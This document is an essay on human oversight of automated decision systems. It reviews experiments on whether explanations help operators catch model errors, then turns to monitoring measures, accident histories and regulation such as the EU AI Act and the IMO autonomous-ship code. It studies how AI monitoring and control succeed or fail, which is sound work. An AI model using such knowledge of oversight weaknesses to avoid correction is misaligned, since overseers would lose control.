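Such an explanation can still help an engineer who knows about the load. If she sees that the sum has no term for it, she has reason to doubt the 40 days. But she has to notice a missing term, which is probably harder than noticing an odd one.

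### Circuit boards and chest X-rays

The argument for explanations is that an engineer who receives only a number can't check it against her own knowledge, so she can't challenge it. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, tested this on people doing tasks similar to their usual work.

At a Siemens factory in Switzerland, 48 workers each inspected 200 pictures of circuit boards. Software scored every board from 0 (almost certainly defective) to 100 (almost certainly sound). Some workers, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap highlighting the areas the software had flagged as suspicious. In a second experiment, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, again with or without heatmaps. Accuracy in the table is the average of two rates: accuracy on cases with a defect or lesion, and accuracy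 on cases without one.

| | Workers, score only | Workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Correct predictions they followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong predictions they overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The workers who saw only the score still overruled 86.4% of the wrong predictions. They weren't shown the reasons for a prediction, but they could see the board next to a picture of a faultless one. People can therefore challenge some automated decisions without seeing the reasons, if they have independent evidence.

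Heatmaps helped the workers catch more of the software's errors, raising the share caught from 86.4% to 96.9%. The gain was small in absolute terms, about half an error per worker, because the software's accuracy figures imply that it was wrong about only five of the 200 boards.

Senoner and colleagues conclude that explanations made experts more likely to overrule wrong predictions, but only their factory results support this. The radiologists in the study overruled fewer wrong predictions with heatmaps than without, and their accuracy rose because they followed more of the correct ones. The drop in overruling may be due to chance, since the software was wrong about only five images, and the paper reports no significance test for it.

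One likely reason for the difference is that a factory worker can compare a highlighted connector with the reference picture in a second or two, whereas a radiologist still has to interpret a highlighted patch of lung. Most ship's engineers would be closer to the radiologist's position, because they would have to interpret a highlighted stretch of a vibration recording.

The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a test in which explanations added little to neurosurgeons' accuracy. The 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans and averaged 82.5% accuracy without AI, 87.7% with its predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and explanations. The last increase was not statistically significant.

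### Doctors with a biased model

These experiments used models that were usually right. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) also tested deliberately biased models in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. Clinicians at hospitals in 13 American states read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and looked at their chest X-rays. According to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

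Jabbour and colleagues found that the clinicians' accuracy was 4.4% higher with a standard model and its explanations than without AI. It was 11.3% lower with biased models, and explanations did not make up for the loss.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the biased models' explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Doctors know that low bone density is not a sign of pneumonia, so the explanations exposed the error, yet the clinicians did no better with them. This result is very hard to reconcile with the idea that operators would catch wrong decisions if they could see the reasons.

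People may treat an explanation as a sign of competence, regardless of its content. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a review, cites an experiment by Bansal and colleagues with over 1,500 participants. Participants were more likely to accept a model's recommendation when it came with an explanation, even if the recommendation was wrong.

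### Three bathrooms in 726 square feet

A heatmap shows which parts of an input influenced a model's output but not how the model used them, so perhaps people need to see the whole calculation. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) tested this idea in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, with four experiments in which 3,800 members of the public estimated apartment prices in one New York neighbourhood with a model's help.

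The model was very simple. It predicted an apartment's price by multiplying each feature by a fixed amount and adding up the results. One version used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and another used eight features. Some participants saw the amounts, while others saw only the predicted price. The predictions were the same for everyone, so any difference in people's answers had to come from the display.

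In the first experiment, participants practised on ten apartments and then priced twelve more, the last two of which were unusual. One was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. The researchers invented the other, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it priced both much too high. Anyone who could see the amount added per bathroom could in principle work out why.

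People who saw the two-feature calculation were best at guessing the model's predictions, with an average error of $132,000, compared with over $200,000 in the other groups. But when people priced the three-bathroom apartment themselves, those who saw either calculation stayed closer to the model's inflated figure than those who saw no calculation. The effect was modest, with the four groups' average estimates ranging from $1.25 million to $1.48 million.

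On ordinary apartments, people with a model made an average error of less than $250,000, compared with $331,000 for people without one. On the unusual real apartment, however, the people without a model were the most accurate.

The second experiment used lower prices and gave the same result. The result did not hold in the third, where participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model. Those who saw the calculation corrected it as well as anyone else.

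The researchers suspected that the extra numbers on the screen had distracted people from the odd apartment, so in the fourth experiment they showed some participants a message that the apartment might be an outlier. These participants corrected the model more, and seeing the calculation no longer put them at a disadvantage.

The experiments show that a person can understand how a model works and be no better at noticing when it is wrong, although an engineer knows gearboxes better than the participants knew Manhattan property and has more at stake. The warning message is a promising remedy for unusual inputs, but software could not issue one when a reading looks ordinary and its meaning has changed.

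### Familiar and unfamiliar cases

Whether people catch out-of-context errors depends partly on how far they rely on a model in unfamiliar conditions. Two studies disagree about this.

In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) recruited 1,296 people for each of three tasks: predicting whether a defendant would violate the terms of pretrial release, predicting whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and guessing someone's profession from a short biography. The defendant models had learned only from people aged at least 25 or 26, and the profession model only from longer biographies. Each participant judged ten cases similar to those the model had learned from and ten that were different, such as younger defendants.

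In both tasks about defendants, people agreed with the model's wrong predictions less often when the case was unfamiliar. In the pretrial task, this was also true of people who never saw the model's predictions. They can't have been detecting its errors, so their own guesses must have differed from the model's more often.

The biography task showed no such pattern. If anything, people agreed with the model slightly more on the unfamiliar biographies, perhaps because these were too short for anyone to be confident.

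Chiang and Yin found the opposite in *You'd Better Stop!*. People relied on a model more in unfamiliar cases, where it performed worse, according to the summary in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (Lai, Carton and colleagues, 2022).

The short biographies suggest how both findings could be right. If new conditions cause the model to make errors but don't confuse the operator, she will disagree with it more often. If they also confuse her, she may rely on the model just when it is least reliable, as an engineer could easily do in her first storm with a new gearbox.

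Liu and colleagues also let some participants change the inputs and see how the prediction changed, as an engineer might check what the order would be if the oil were cooler. In the tasks about defendants, these participants rated the help as more useful than those with fixed explanations did, but they were no less likely to agree with wrong predictions.

### Faster and more confident

Newer research covers AI agents, which can describe each of their steps in ordinary language. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* reports three studies of twelve people each. In the first, participants had the usual display, a long list of the agent's actions with summaries, and missed small but important errors. When the task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, ten of twelve attempts ended in a wrong answer.

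The researchers then built a display that shows the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In the final study, people found errors faster with it, by 0.65 standard deviations (a measure of how widely results vary). Their accuracy improved by only 0.18 standard deviations, which the researchers did not consider meaningful. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right, by 0.85 standard deviations.

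Twelve people are too few to rule out a useful gain in accuracy. But if the pattern holds, the display would make the remaining errors harder to catch, because people would be more confident that there were none. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often justified doing so by calling the agent's process "reasonable". This is especially risky with out-of-context errors, where a reasonable process leads to a wrong answer.

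Some recent studies measure people's opinions of explanations, so they can't show whether the explanations help people catch errors. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), for example, measures how well people feel they understand heatmaps that a language model has explained in words, and how much they trust those heatmaps. Given the results with agents, high ratings could be a bad sign as easily as a good one.

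### Maintenance engineers and control rooms

No published experiment seems to have given maintenance engineers a mixture of right and wrong repair orders, with and without reasons, and counted the errors they caught. The Siemens workers have the most similar occupation, but they look for visible defects and do not predict failures.

*Managing the unexpected* (2025) is closer in setting. It analyses how people responded to alarms in a simulated formaldehyde plant under four kinds of support, and looks for behaviour that predicts a correct response. But it compares each kind of support as a whole, so it can't isolate the effect of an explanation.

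Results from a real maintenance model show why such a test would be worth running. *An Empirical Study on Predictive Maintenance for Component X* (Dimidov et al., 2026) describes a model trained to predict failures of one component in Scania trucks. In the final test, the model put 3,052 of 5,045 trucks in the most urgent of five classes. Only 51 of them belonged there, and 2,928 belonged in the least urgent class. The model still caught 51 of the 60 most urgent cases, which may justify the false alarms if a breakdown costs far more than a check.

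Dimidov and colleagues explain the model's predictions with SHAP, arguing that engineers and fleet managers need to understand the reasoning behind each suggestion. A workshop with 3,052 urgent warnings needs some way to sort them, but only a test with mechanics would show whether SHAP values help them find the 51.

### Models simple enough to read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that, where the stakes are high, people should stop explaining opaque models and use models simple enough to read. An explanation of an opaque model is a second, simpler model. It must be wrong somewhere, or it could replace the original. A readable model needs no separate explanation. An invented one for the bearing might be:

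days left = 100 − 10 × vibration in mm/s − (oil temperature in °C − 60)

At 4 mm/s and 80°C this gives 100 − 40 − 20 = 40 days. The engineer can redo the calculation and see that it does not include load.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues cite evidence that simple models are as accurate as complex ones in some domains. Raw vibration data is a harder case, because a short formula can't use thousands of readings a second until someone has extracted the right features from them.

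The apartment study is a harder objection to answer, because it used the kind of readable model Rudin recommends, and people who could read the model corrected it less than people who couldn't. But those people were pricing one apartment after another. Someone with an afternoon to review the model before its release would probably have noticed that it added $350,000 to the price of a one-bedroom apartment for a third bathroom. Readable models may therefore help reviewers at the supplier or the shipping company more than an engineer who has been given an order.

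### Telling operators the limits

Suppliers could explain what a decision assumes instead of how the model works. A maintenance order might state that the bearing needs replacing in 40 days at average load, and that the model does not measure load. An engineer on a ship under heavy load could then see, without knowing any statistics, that the bearing may need replacing sooner.

Some evidence supports this approach. *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task* (Rieger, Schindler and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which telling people about one specific weakness of the system improved performance. The outlier message in the apartment study worked similarly, by alerting people when to be suspicious.

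Operators also seem to want this information. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, held workshops in which experts checked an AI system's grading of student tests. Many tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about using what they knew of the system's strengths and weaknesses to look for points it had wrongly awarded.

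Users can even work out a model's limits themselves. Lai and colleagues asked 240 people to write rules for when to trust a model that detects toxic comments, for instance only when a comment contains a certain word. With these rules, a larger share of the comments the model flagged were toxic than when it worked alone. But when the model had been trained on a different set of comments, even with the rules it did no better than a simple keyword filter.

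Stating a system's limits is only a partial remedy. People who used the agent display, which listed assumptions, were not meaningfully more accurate. A supplier can also warn only about conditions it has thought of, which may not include a sandbank. If it listed every assumption it could think of, the engineer would probably stop reading.

### Opacity combined with autonomy

Explaining an automated decision is of little use if nobody can act on the explanation. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) argue that opacity and autonomy make each other's risks worse. In their example, security services use an opaque system to identify threats, and it flags someone who is unarmed. A person reviews the video, sees no weapon and prevents any harm. If the same system controls a weapon that fires without approval, there may be nobody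 to stop it from firing at that person.

The example illustrates the danger of autonomy but does not show that opacity adds to it. The reviewer did not need to know why the system had flagged that person, and never learned, because the video was enough. If the weapon fired by itself, an explanation would come too late to prevent the shot.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a system would give 100 wrong orders. An engineer who must approve each order catches 60% of the wrong ones if she gets good reasons for them and 50% if she gets none. If the software acts alone, she catches none. Someone can also review a readable model before use. Suppose this review prevents half of the wrong orders.

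| Wrong orders carried out | Opaque model | Readable model, no review | Readable model, reviewed before use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer approves each order | 50 | 40 | 20 |
| Software acts alone | 100 | 100 | 50 |

Without a review, opacity adds 10 errors when the engineer has a say and none when the software acts alone. With a review, it adds 30 errors when she has a say and 50 when she does not, so autonomy makes opacity more harmful only when there is a review.

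Wood and Rebera also argue that users who don't know what mistakes a system might make can't restrict it to conditions where it is safe, which matters most when nobody will check its individual decisions. The argument is philosophical and has no data behind it, but it is sound as long as somebody actually reviews the system. MCAS was readable software that acted by itself, yet it went into service with a serious flaw.

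### Which gaps explanations can close

Where no explanation exists, a supplier can provide one, most reliably by choosing an interpretable model. Where only the supplier has the explanation, a contract term and plainer wording would get it to the ship at little cost. These changes are worthwhile, but the experiments with doctors suggest they will catch fewer errors than their advocates expect.

False explanations are harder to deal with because the engineer can't recognise one by reading it, so the supplier has to test the explanations. If an explanation gives high vibration as the main reason for an order, lowering the vibration in the input should change the order substantially.

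Explaining how a model works cannot supply a fact that the model never had. If the explanation lists the model's inputs and assumptions, the engineer can add the missing load herself, provided that she knows it and realises that it matters. But she gets an explanation only when there is an order to explain, and a missed fault produces no order. The centre could help her catch missed faults by sending a daily report of what it had checked and assumed, but after a few months of healthy gearboxes she would have little reason to open it.

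## Measures that restore detection and control

The centre's daily report has some use even if nobody reads it. After a few months the engineer may stop reading it, but she could still notice if it stopped arriving, which would be a sign that something between the gearbox and her screen had failed.

Hardly anyone has tested such measures on maintenance crews. Most of the evidence comes from accidents that the measures might have prevented, and it is weaker than evidence from a trial would be.

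### A signal that the monitoring works

A heartbeat is a message that the sender transmits at regular intervals, such as every minute or every hour. The receiver raises an alarm when one fails to arrive, so engineers don't mistake a failed connection for a healthy gearbox.

In the earlier example of 10,000 checks, 29 faults never appeared on the engineer's screen, 19 of them because an alert got lost. A heartbeat that revealed every lost alert would leave only ten faults hidden. After the ship dropped to half load, however, the software itself missed 140 of the 146 hidden faults, so the heartbeat would expose only six.

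A heartbeat also has to pass through the program it is meant to check. In Ohio, readings from the network kept reaching FirstEnergy's screens after the alarm program had stopped, so a heartbeat from the sensors that bypassed the alarm program would have looked normal.

The most thorough test is to feed a known fault signal in at the sensor and check that the right alert appears on the ship. This would expose a wrong email address as well as a broken cable. Engineers test acoustic sensors in a similar way, by snapping a pencil lead against the structure. That test might have shown whether the three quiet channels on the *Titan* were dead. A simulated bearing fault on G-REDL would have produced no alert, because none of the indicators that could trigger one concerned bearings.

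### Independent indicators on site

A heartbeat signal can't show that a running system is making errors. To detect them, an engineer needs a check that doesn't depend on the software she is checking, such as a gauge, a warning light or the feel of the casing.

Suppose that such an indicator detects 95% of faults, gives false alarms in 5% of checks on healthy gearboxes, and makes its mistakes independently of the software. At half load the software catches only 30% of faults. If the engineer acts when either one gives a warning, she misses only the faults that both miss:

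0.70 × 0.05 = 3.5%

She therefore catches 96.5% of faults, but false alarms rise from 5% to nearly 10% of healthy checks. If she waits until both agree, false alarms almost disappear, but at half load she catches only 28.5% of faults.

The result depends on the two being independent, and a second accelerometer on the same casing would not be independent of the first. The indicator must also measure the right thing, unlike the valve light at Three Mile Island, which showed the signal to close the valve rather than its position.

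A new code for autonomous ships applies this principle to fires. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted the code in May 2026 and included the text in its *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026). The code recommends that the means of confirming a fire be independent of the means of detecting it. For example, a camera could confirm a smoke detector's alarm. The code's chapter on machinery has no equivalent recommendation for a worn bearing.

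### Written limits on what the system may decide

A supplier can also specify in writing the conditions under which its software may make decisions, which engineers call the operational design domain. For the gearbox, these might be a load of 80–100%, an oil temperature between 50 and 90°C, and no contact with the seabed since the last inspection. Outside these conditions, the software could still show its diagnosis, but the engineer would make the decision.

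Software can check the load and the oil temperature if it receives the readings. The IMO code recommends that each autonomous system be able to detect whether it is within its limits, and that the ship raise an alert when a critical system has exceeded its limits or is about to. No sensor reports contact with the seabed, so the centre has to ask. Adding the question "Has the ship touched anything?" to the daily log would take almost no effort, and the analyst would learn from the answer that the ship touched a sandbank last night.

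Written limits cover only the conditions people anticipated, and they are only as reliable as the tests that support them. No tests supported OceanGate's limit on loud events. People also have to act on the limits. The experiments in which operators did better after hearing about one specific weakness suggest that people will do so, at least when the list is short.

### Detectors for unusual inputs

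Where nobody has written down a limit, software can look for inputs unlike its training data. The basic method scores each input by how much it differs from that data and flags any input that scores above a threshold.

The simplest score is the distance from the average, measured in standard deviations. If healthy readings average 4 mm/s with a standard deviation of 0.5, a reading of 6 mm/s scores:

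(6 − 4) / 0.5 = 4

With a threshold of 3, the software flags it. For images and raw vibration recordings, detectors usually measure the distance between features a network has extracted, or treat low confidence in the network's answer as a sign of unusual input.

If healthy readings follow a bell curve, a threshold of three standard deviations from the average would falsely flag about 0.27% of them. A sensor that reports every minute takes 1,440 readings a day, so the engineer would get about four false flags a day. A higher threshold would prevent most of these but would also miss more of the unusual readings.

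Detectors work better when the input is more unusual. On OpenOOD, a public set of tests for image classifiers, the leading methods of 2024 scored above 95% at separating familiar kinds of object from very different pictures, but only around 80% at best when the new objects resembled the familiar ones. Guessing would score 50%. Detecting a worn gearbox on a new ship is probably more like the harder test.

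A detector that receives only the reading would not flag 4 mm/s at half load, because the same reading is common and healthy at full load.

The same method works once the detector also receives load data. The expected reading at half load is 2 mm/s, so the 4 mm/s reading scores (4 − 2) / 0.5 = 4, which is over the threshold. The reading and the load are each normal on their own, but the combination is unusual. An owner worried about this error should therefore buy a load sensor before a more sophisticated detector.

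### A safe default when no one answers

A flag is of little use if nobody responds to it. A safe default is an action, chosen in advance, that the system takes in that case. The Waymo car in Austin had one, since it stood still while waiting for the remote agent.

In the IMO code, a fallback state is a condition that the designers define beforehand. The ship enters it when it can no longer stay within its limits or, if necessary, when the link to shore fails. The ship should notify both the crew and the remote operators. Depending on the risks, several fallback states should be available at once, since drifting may be safe in open water but disastrous near rocks.

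For the gearbox, the default can be much slower. If no valid analysis has reached the ship for seven days, the crew could go back to checking the bearings by hand. Suppose the check takes two days and the P-F interval under heavy load is 15 days. In the worst case, damage becomes detectable just after the last valid analysis, and the crew finds it with 15 − 7 − 2 = 6 days left before failure. If the crew waited 30 days instead, a bearing could fail before they started the check.

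A default is also an automated decision, so it can be wrong for the circumstances. Cruise's car dragged a pedestrian as it pulled over after its software misclassified a collision as a side impact. The driverless truck at Goonyella Riverside became dangerous only when its connection to the central system returned. The IMO code addresses that problem by specifying that nobody should be able to start machinery remotely while someone on board is working on it.

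A default is even weaker when it depends on people to carry it out. Enbridge's staff did not follow their ten-minute rule because they had already explained the alarms away. Software that blocked a restart until someone had checked the line near Marshall might have prevented most of the spill.

### Authority to stop

The person on site may know that a decision is wrong before any default applies. A maintenance contract could let the engineer slow the shaft or postpone an order without asking, and require the centre to respond to her reasons within a day. This would help when she is right but lacks the authority to act, but not when she hasn't noticed the error. The engineers in Aberdeen, for example, had full authority to ground G-REDL but kept it flying.

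Her authority also has to survive her mistakes, because an engineer who gets a reprimand for one needless stop will hesitate over the next.

An owner can check whether engineers really have the authority to refuse orders by counting how often they do. In the earlier example, 72% of the alerts that reached the ship were false. If engineers had received a thousand such alerts and never objected to the resulting orders, it would be hard to believe they felt free to object.

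### Trials with the people who will do the work

Designers often guess how people will respond. Boeing assumed that pilots would react to MCAS within three seconds, and a trial with ordinary crews and no advance warning could have tested that assumption. Testers could run a trial of a monitoring centre by operating the system on a working ship, planting faults that the software will miss, and counting how many the engineer catches.

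The IMO code recommends that remote operators take part in testing the system in realistic scenarios before it is certified, but does not extend this recommendation to the crew on board. Under the code, a centre approved to control one ship may also need a new review before it adds another, which fits the finding that people supervised three ferries less well than one.

A trial needs many planted faults to show that an operator rarely misses them. Suppose an engineer catches 30 out of 30. If she misses one fault in ten on average, the chance of that result is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. The result therefore makes a miss rate above 10% unlikely, but it does not rule out 5%. To show that she misses fewer than one in a hundred, the owner would have to plant about 300 faults, and she would have to catch them all. People also pay more attention when they know they are being tested, and a trial can include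 only faults that someone has thought of.

### Reports on opened parts

Workshop inspections reveal some faults that no one imagined. When mechanics open a gearbox, they learn whether the software was right about it, but the ship's crew may never find out. The AAIB's *Report on the accident to Aerospatiale (Eurocopter) AS332 L2 Super Puma, G-REDL* (2011) found no formal requirement to report on the condition of parts that engineers had removed because of monitoring alerts.

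Opening parts after an alert reveals false alarms, but finding missed faults requires opening gearboxes that the software passed as healthy, which costs much less during a routine overhaul. Based on the earlier figures, 1,000 gearboxes passed as healthy would contain about three faults in usual conditions and about 15 after the change to half load, a difference that the owner of a large fleet would notice. With 50 gearboxes, the expected number is below one in both cases, so a small owner would have to pool results with others.

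The G-REDL investigators examined two gears that engineers had removed from other gearboxes because their surfaces were flaking. In both, cracks had grown through the hardened outer layer. The manufacturer had decided years earlier that this kind of surface damage would not endanger the helicopter, and it had not sent every rejected gear to a laboratory. Regular laboratory reports on rejected gears might have led it to reconsider, although such reports always come too late to prevent the failure being examined.

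The table sets the measures against four failures.

| Measure | Warning lost on the way | Input unlike the training data | Ordinary reading with a changed meaning | Wrong action under way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat or planted fault | Yes | No | Only if the test includes it | No |
| Independent indicator on site | Yes, if it shows the same fault | Often | Often | Reveals it but can't stop it |
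| Written limits | No | If someone foresaw the condition | If someone measures or reports the condition | May prevent it |
| Detector for unusual inputs | No | Often | No | Only with a safe default |
| Safe default | With a heartbeat | With a detector | No | Yes, if triggered in time |
| Authority to stop | No | No | No | Yes, if the operator knows and has time |
| Trials with operators | Before service | For conditions tried | For conditions tried | Tests whether people can stop it |
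| Reports on opened parts | Afterwards | Afterwards | Afterwards | No |

The measures are weakest in the column for changed meaning. Those that help there all add information from outside the software, supplied by a sensor, a crew member or a mechanic inspecting the open gearbox.

### What became of the G-REDL recommendations

The AAIB, Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, made 17 recommendations after the G-REDL accident. EASA, the European aviation regulator, made extra inspections compulsory ten days after the crash, and later that year required operators to remove the magnets that had kept debris away from the lower detector. Three other recommendations, which would have given operators more information, were less successful. The AAIB published the replies with its assessment of each.

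The investigators wanted a cockpit warning from the detector beside the gears that failed. Eurocopter, the manufacturer, refused. It pointed out that this model had been certified under earlier rules, which did not require such a light. It also argued that a flake can sit on the magnet without touching both contacts, so a mechanic inspecting the detector may find it before any light comes on. The company offered the light as an option to customers who asked for it, and the AAIB rated the response "Not Adequate".

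Eurocopter's argument about flakes has some force. The company shortened the inspection interval to 25 flying hours for detectors without a cockpit light, compared with 50 for those with one. Mechanics found the flake on G-REDL 36 flying hours before the crash. If that is typical, checks every 25 hours would give at least 11 hours' notice. But the notice helps only if mechanics recognise what they find, and at Aberdeen they did not. A light would also have given the pilots a reason to ask questions.

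Eurocopter also refused to add further means of detecting wear, such as analysis of metal in the gearbox oil. Oil analysis measures fine particles that float in the oil, whereas flakes from a damaged gear sink or stick to the magnets. The company had also found that the method led to many needless gearbox removals on older helicopters. These are good reasons to doubt oil analysis, but it was only one example of a further method, and Eurocopter concluded that none was necessary. The AAIB again rated the reply "Not Adequate". EASA started a research project on better ways to detect damage in these bearings.

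On 29 April 2016 an EC225 lost its rotor near Turøy in Norway, killing all 13 people aboard. The same kind of gear had cracked as on G-REDL. The EC225 had the cockpit light that Eurocopter had declined to fit to G-REDL's type, but the detectors gave no warning. The Norwegian investigators concluded in 2018 that the existing monitoring was unlikely to detect a failure that developed in this way. The accident suggests that the light was the less important of the two refused measures. Oil analysis might also have failed, since it may miss a crack that sheds little metal.

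The AAIB asked Britain's Civil Aviation Authority to update its guidance so that operators would receive detailed condition reports on removed parts. CAA's *Follow-up Action on Occurrence Report* (2012) records that the authority first refused, because EASA was responsible for the binding rules, but later promised to update the guidance by the end of 2012. The AAIB accepted this promise as adequate and closed the matter, although the authority acknowledged that guidance would carry limited weight without changes to EASA's rules and would not affect operators elsewhere in Europe.

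### What the rules require

Unlike a law, a recommendation made after an accident does not bind the manufacturer. But many of the relevant rules are also voluntary or have not yet taken effect. The table shows their status in early December 2026.

| Rule | Status | Who gets the means to check or stop |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Law, but applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Whoever the user organisation assigns, on site or elsewhere |
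| EU Machinery Regulation, supervisory function | Law, applies from 20 January 2027 | The remote supervisor |
| IMO code for autonomous ships | Voluntary since 1 July 2026 | Remote operators and any crew on board |
| American rules for driverless cars | Federal rules on driving behaviour in preparation | Mostly the company's remote staff |
| Norwegian offshore regulations | In force | People on the installation and in its control room |
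| British nuclear assessment principles | In use | Staff at the plant |

#### The European Union

The AI Act divides oversight duties between suppliers and users. Under Article 14, the supplier of a high-risk system must design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, spot anomalies, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An employer must also tell workers before it uses such a system at their workplace. Similar notice would have helped the first 737 MAX crews, who were not told about the aircraft's automated flight-control software, MCAS.

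These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. A supplier that has lawfully sold even one unit of a model before the relevant date can generally keep selling that model without meeting the duties, as long as the design stays the same.

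The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component, which often determines whether a system counts as high-risk. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that software is no longer a safety component if it serves only to optimise performance or make a service more efficient. The supplier determines the intended purpose, so it might well describe gearbox monitoring as a way to save on maintenance. The software would still be a safety component if its "failure or malfunctioning" endangers people. An out-of-context error involves no malfunction, so the classification could depend on whether a court regards a missed crack as a failure.

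Articles 14 and 26 will not apply directly to AI in machines such as factory robots. Instead, the European Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation by August 2028. The list of provisions to carry over includes the section containing Article 14 but omits Article 26. The omission is understandable, because the Machinery Regulation applies mainly to manufacturers. But while manufacturers will have to make oversight possible, the employer's duty to give the overseer real authority will have to come from another law.

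Neither article specifies where the overseer must be. If the monitoring centre is the organisation using the model, it can assign one of its own analysts to the role, and the ship's engineer gains nothing. She may fall outside both articles anyway, because marine equipment has been on the separate track from the start.

The Machinery Regulation's rules for remote supervision of autonomous mobile machines, such as driverless tractors, are sensible protections against a repeat of the Goonyella incident. *The new machinery regulation is published*, from CEMA, the European association of farm machinery makers, explains that the machine must send the supervisor information and alerts, and that the supervisor can stop and restart it. HMS Networks, a maker of industrial communications equipment, also describes the supervisor as receiving the information remotely. The supervisor may restart the machine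 only with a view of its working area, directly or by camera, and the machine must not run when the supervisory function is inactive.

They protect the person beside the machine only if the supervisor is paying attention, because that person does not receive the alerts. Her direct protection comes from older requirements, especially the emergency stop. The Regulation does not cover machinery installed on seagoing ships, so it does not help the engineer either.

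#### Autonomous ships

The IMO code comes closest to addressing the concerns of Oldfield and colleagues. It recommends that everyone responsible for managing the ship's operation, on board or ashore, be able to interpret the system's reports, verify its decisions and override it, with ample time and enough information to do so. If anyone is on board, the master must be on board too.

The override should be simple, independent of the system it controls, and take effect immediately. It works from places where someone can exercise control, but the code also allows only one place to have control at any moment. This rule prevents the bridge and the shore from steering in opposite directions. Unless the designers treat stopping separately from steering, it could also make a crew member wait for a transfer of control while the ship heads for a sandbank.

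A centre could make the same mistake on many ships, so one recommendation is that the system raise an alarm when abnormal conditions affect more than one vessel. This would help with a fault that produces warnings across a fleet, but not with one that the software treats as normal on every ship.

The code took effect on 1 July 2026, but no country has to apply it. IMO expects its members to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030, for entry into force on 1 January 2032 (*New international framework will regulate ships*, 2026). The code applies to cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more (U.S. Coast Guard, 2026) and excludes warships, including the submarines that prompted the argument.

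A conventional cargo ship with a remotely monitored gearbox is probably also outside the code. According to the preamble, enhanced automation alone does not make a ship autonomous under the code. But the code's definition of a control action includes analysing information, and remote diagnosis replaces analysis that an engineer used to do, so a national authority could reasonably decide either way.

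#### Driverless cars

American federal car standards mostly cover the vehicle and its equipment. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the government was still developing requirements for how driverless cars behave on the road.

Regulators have also been removing requirements for controls inside the car. Funk (2026), in *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels*, reported that Amazon's Zoox could deploy up to 2,500 cars without steering wheels over two years and charge for rides, once it had state and local approval. A proposal to allow driverless cars without brake pedals was still pending. Passengers are not operators, and a brake pedal within their reach has its own dangers, but without one they depend on whatever stop request the company provides.

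Since July 2026, California law has required driverless cars to let emergency workers beside them speak to a remote person who can immobilise the car. A firefighter who wants the car stopped must still persuade that person, who can't sense everything at the scene, such as the smell of smoke.

Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving addresses the error in Austin more directly. It requires a "technical supervisor", who may be remote and can approve manoeuvres or deactivate the vehicle. The vehicle must check any manoeuvre the supervisor proposes and, if it would endanger people, refuse it and move to a safe state. An agent's answer would then not be final, although the vehicle would still have to detect the danger.

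#### Norwegian offshore platforms and British nuclear plants

Older industries put more emphasis on the people at the plant. Norway's offshore regulator requires installations to have an emergency shutdown system that people can activate by hand from points around the platform. The control room must also be able to bring the platform to a safe state when the programmable parts of the system fail. A worker who sees a gas leak can therefore start a shutdown without waiting for a computer to detect the leak or a distant supervisor to agree. The rule offers little protection on a platform that normally has no crew, because nobody is usually there to activate the system by hand.

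Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation expects safety systems to start automatically when a fault develops too quickly for people to handle. It also expects staff to be able to start these systems themselves, but not to cancel a correct safety action. This restriction would have saved the core at Three Mile Island. In 2024 the regulator and its American and Canadian counterparts published principles for AI in nuclear plants. They advise designers to consider both how much autonomy a system has and what would happen if it failed, which is sound but very general advice.

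Neither regulator wrote these protections with machine learning in mind, but they still work for a trained model because an operator can shut the system down by hand whatever caused the software fault. However, the operator has to notice the fault first.

### Oversight that exists only on paper

A company could comply with most of these rules and still have nobody able to catch an error. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly can't perform the oversight the policies require. He argued that such policies worsen the problem by making faulty systems look safe and letting officials and suppliers avoid responsibility.

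The IMO code is vulnerable to this objection. It recommends that crew and remote operators "always be able and prepared to take over" without risk to the task, but Bainbridge doubted that people who watch reliable automation could do this. The code also recommends that watchkeeping duties keep people attentive, but does not explain how. Yet a human master remains responsible for the ship at all times, and may get the blame for an error that even an attentive person could not have caught.

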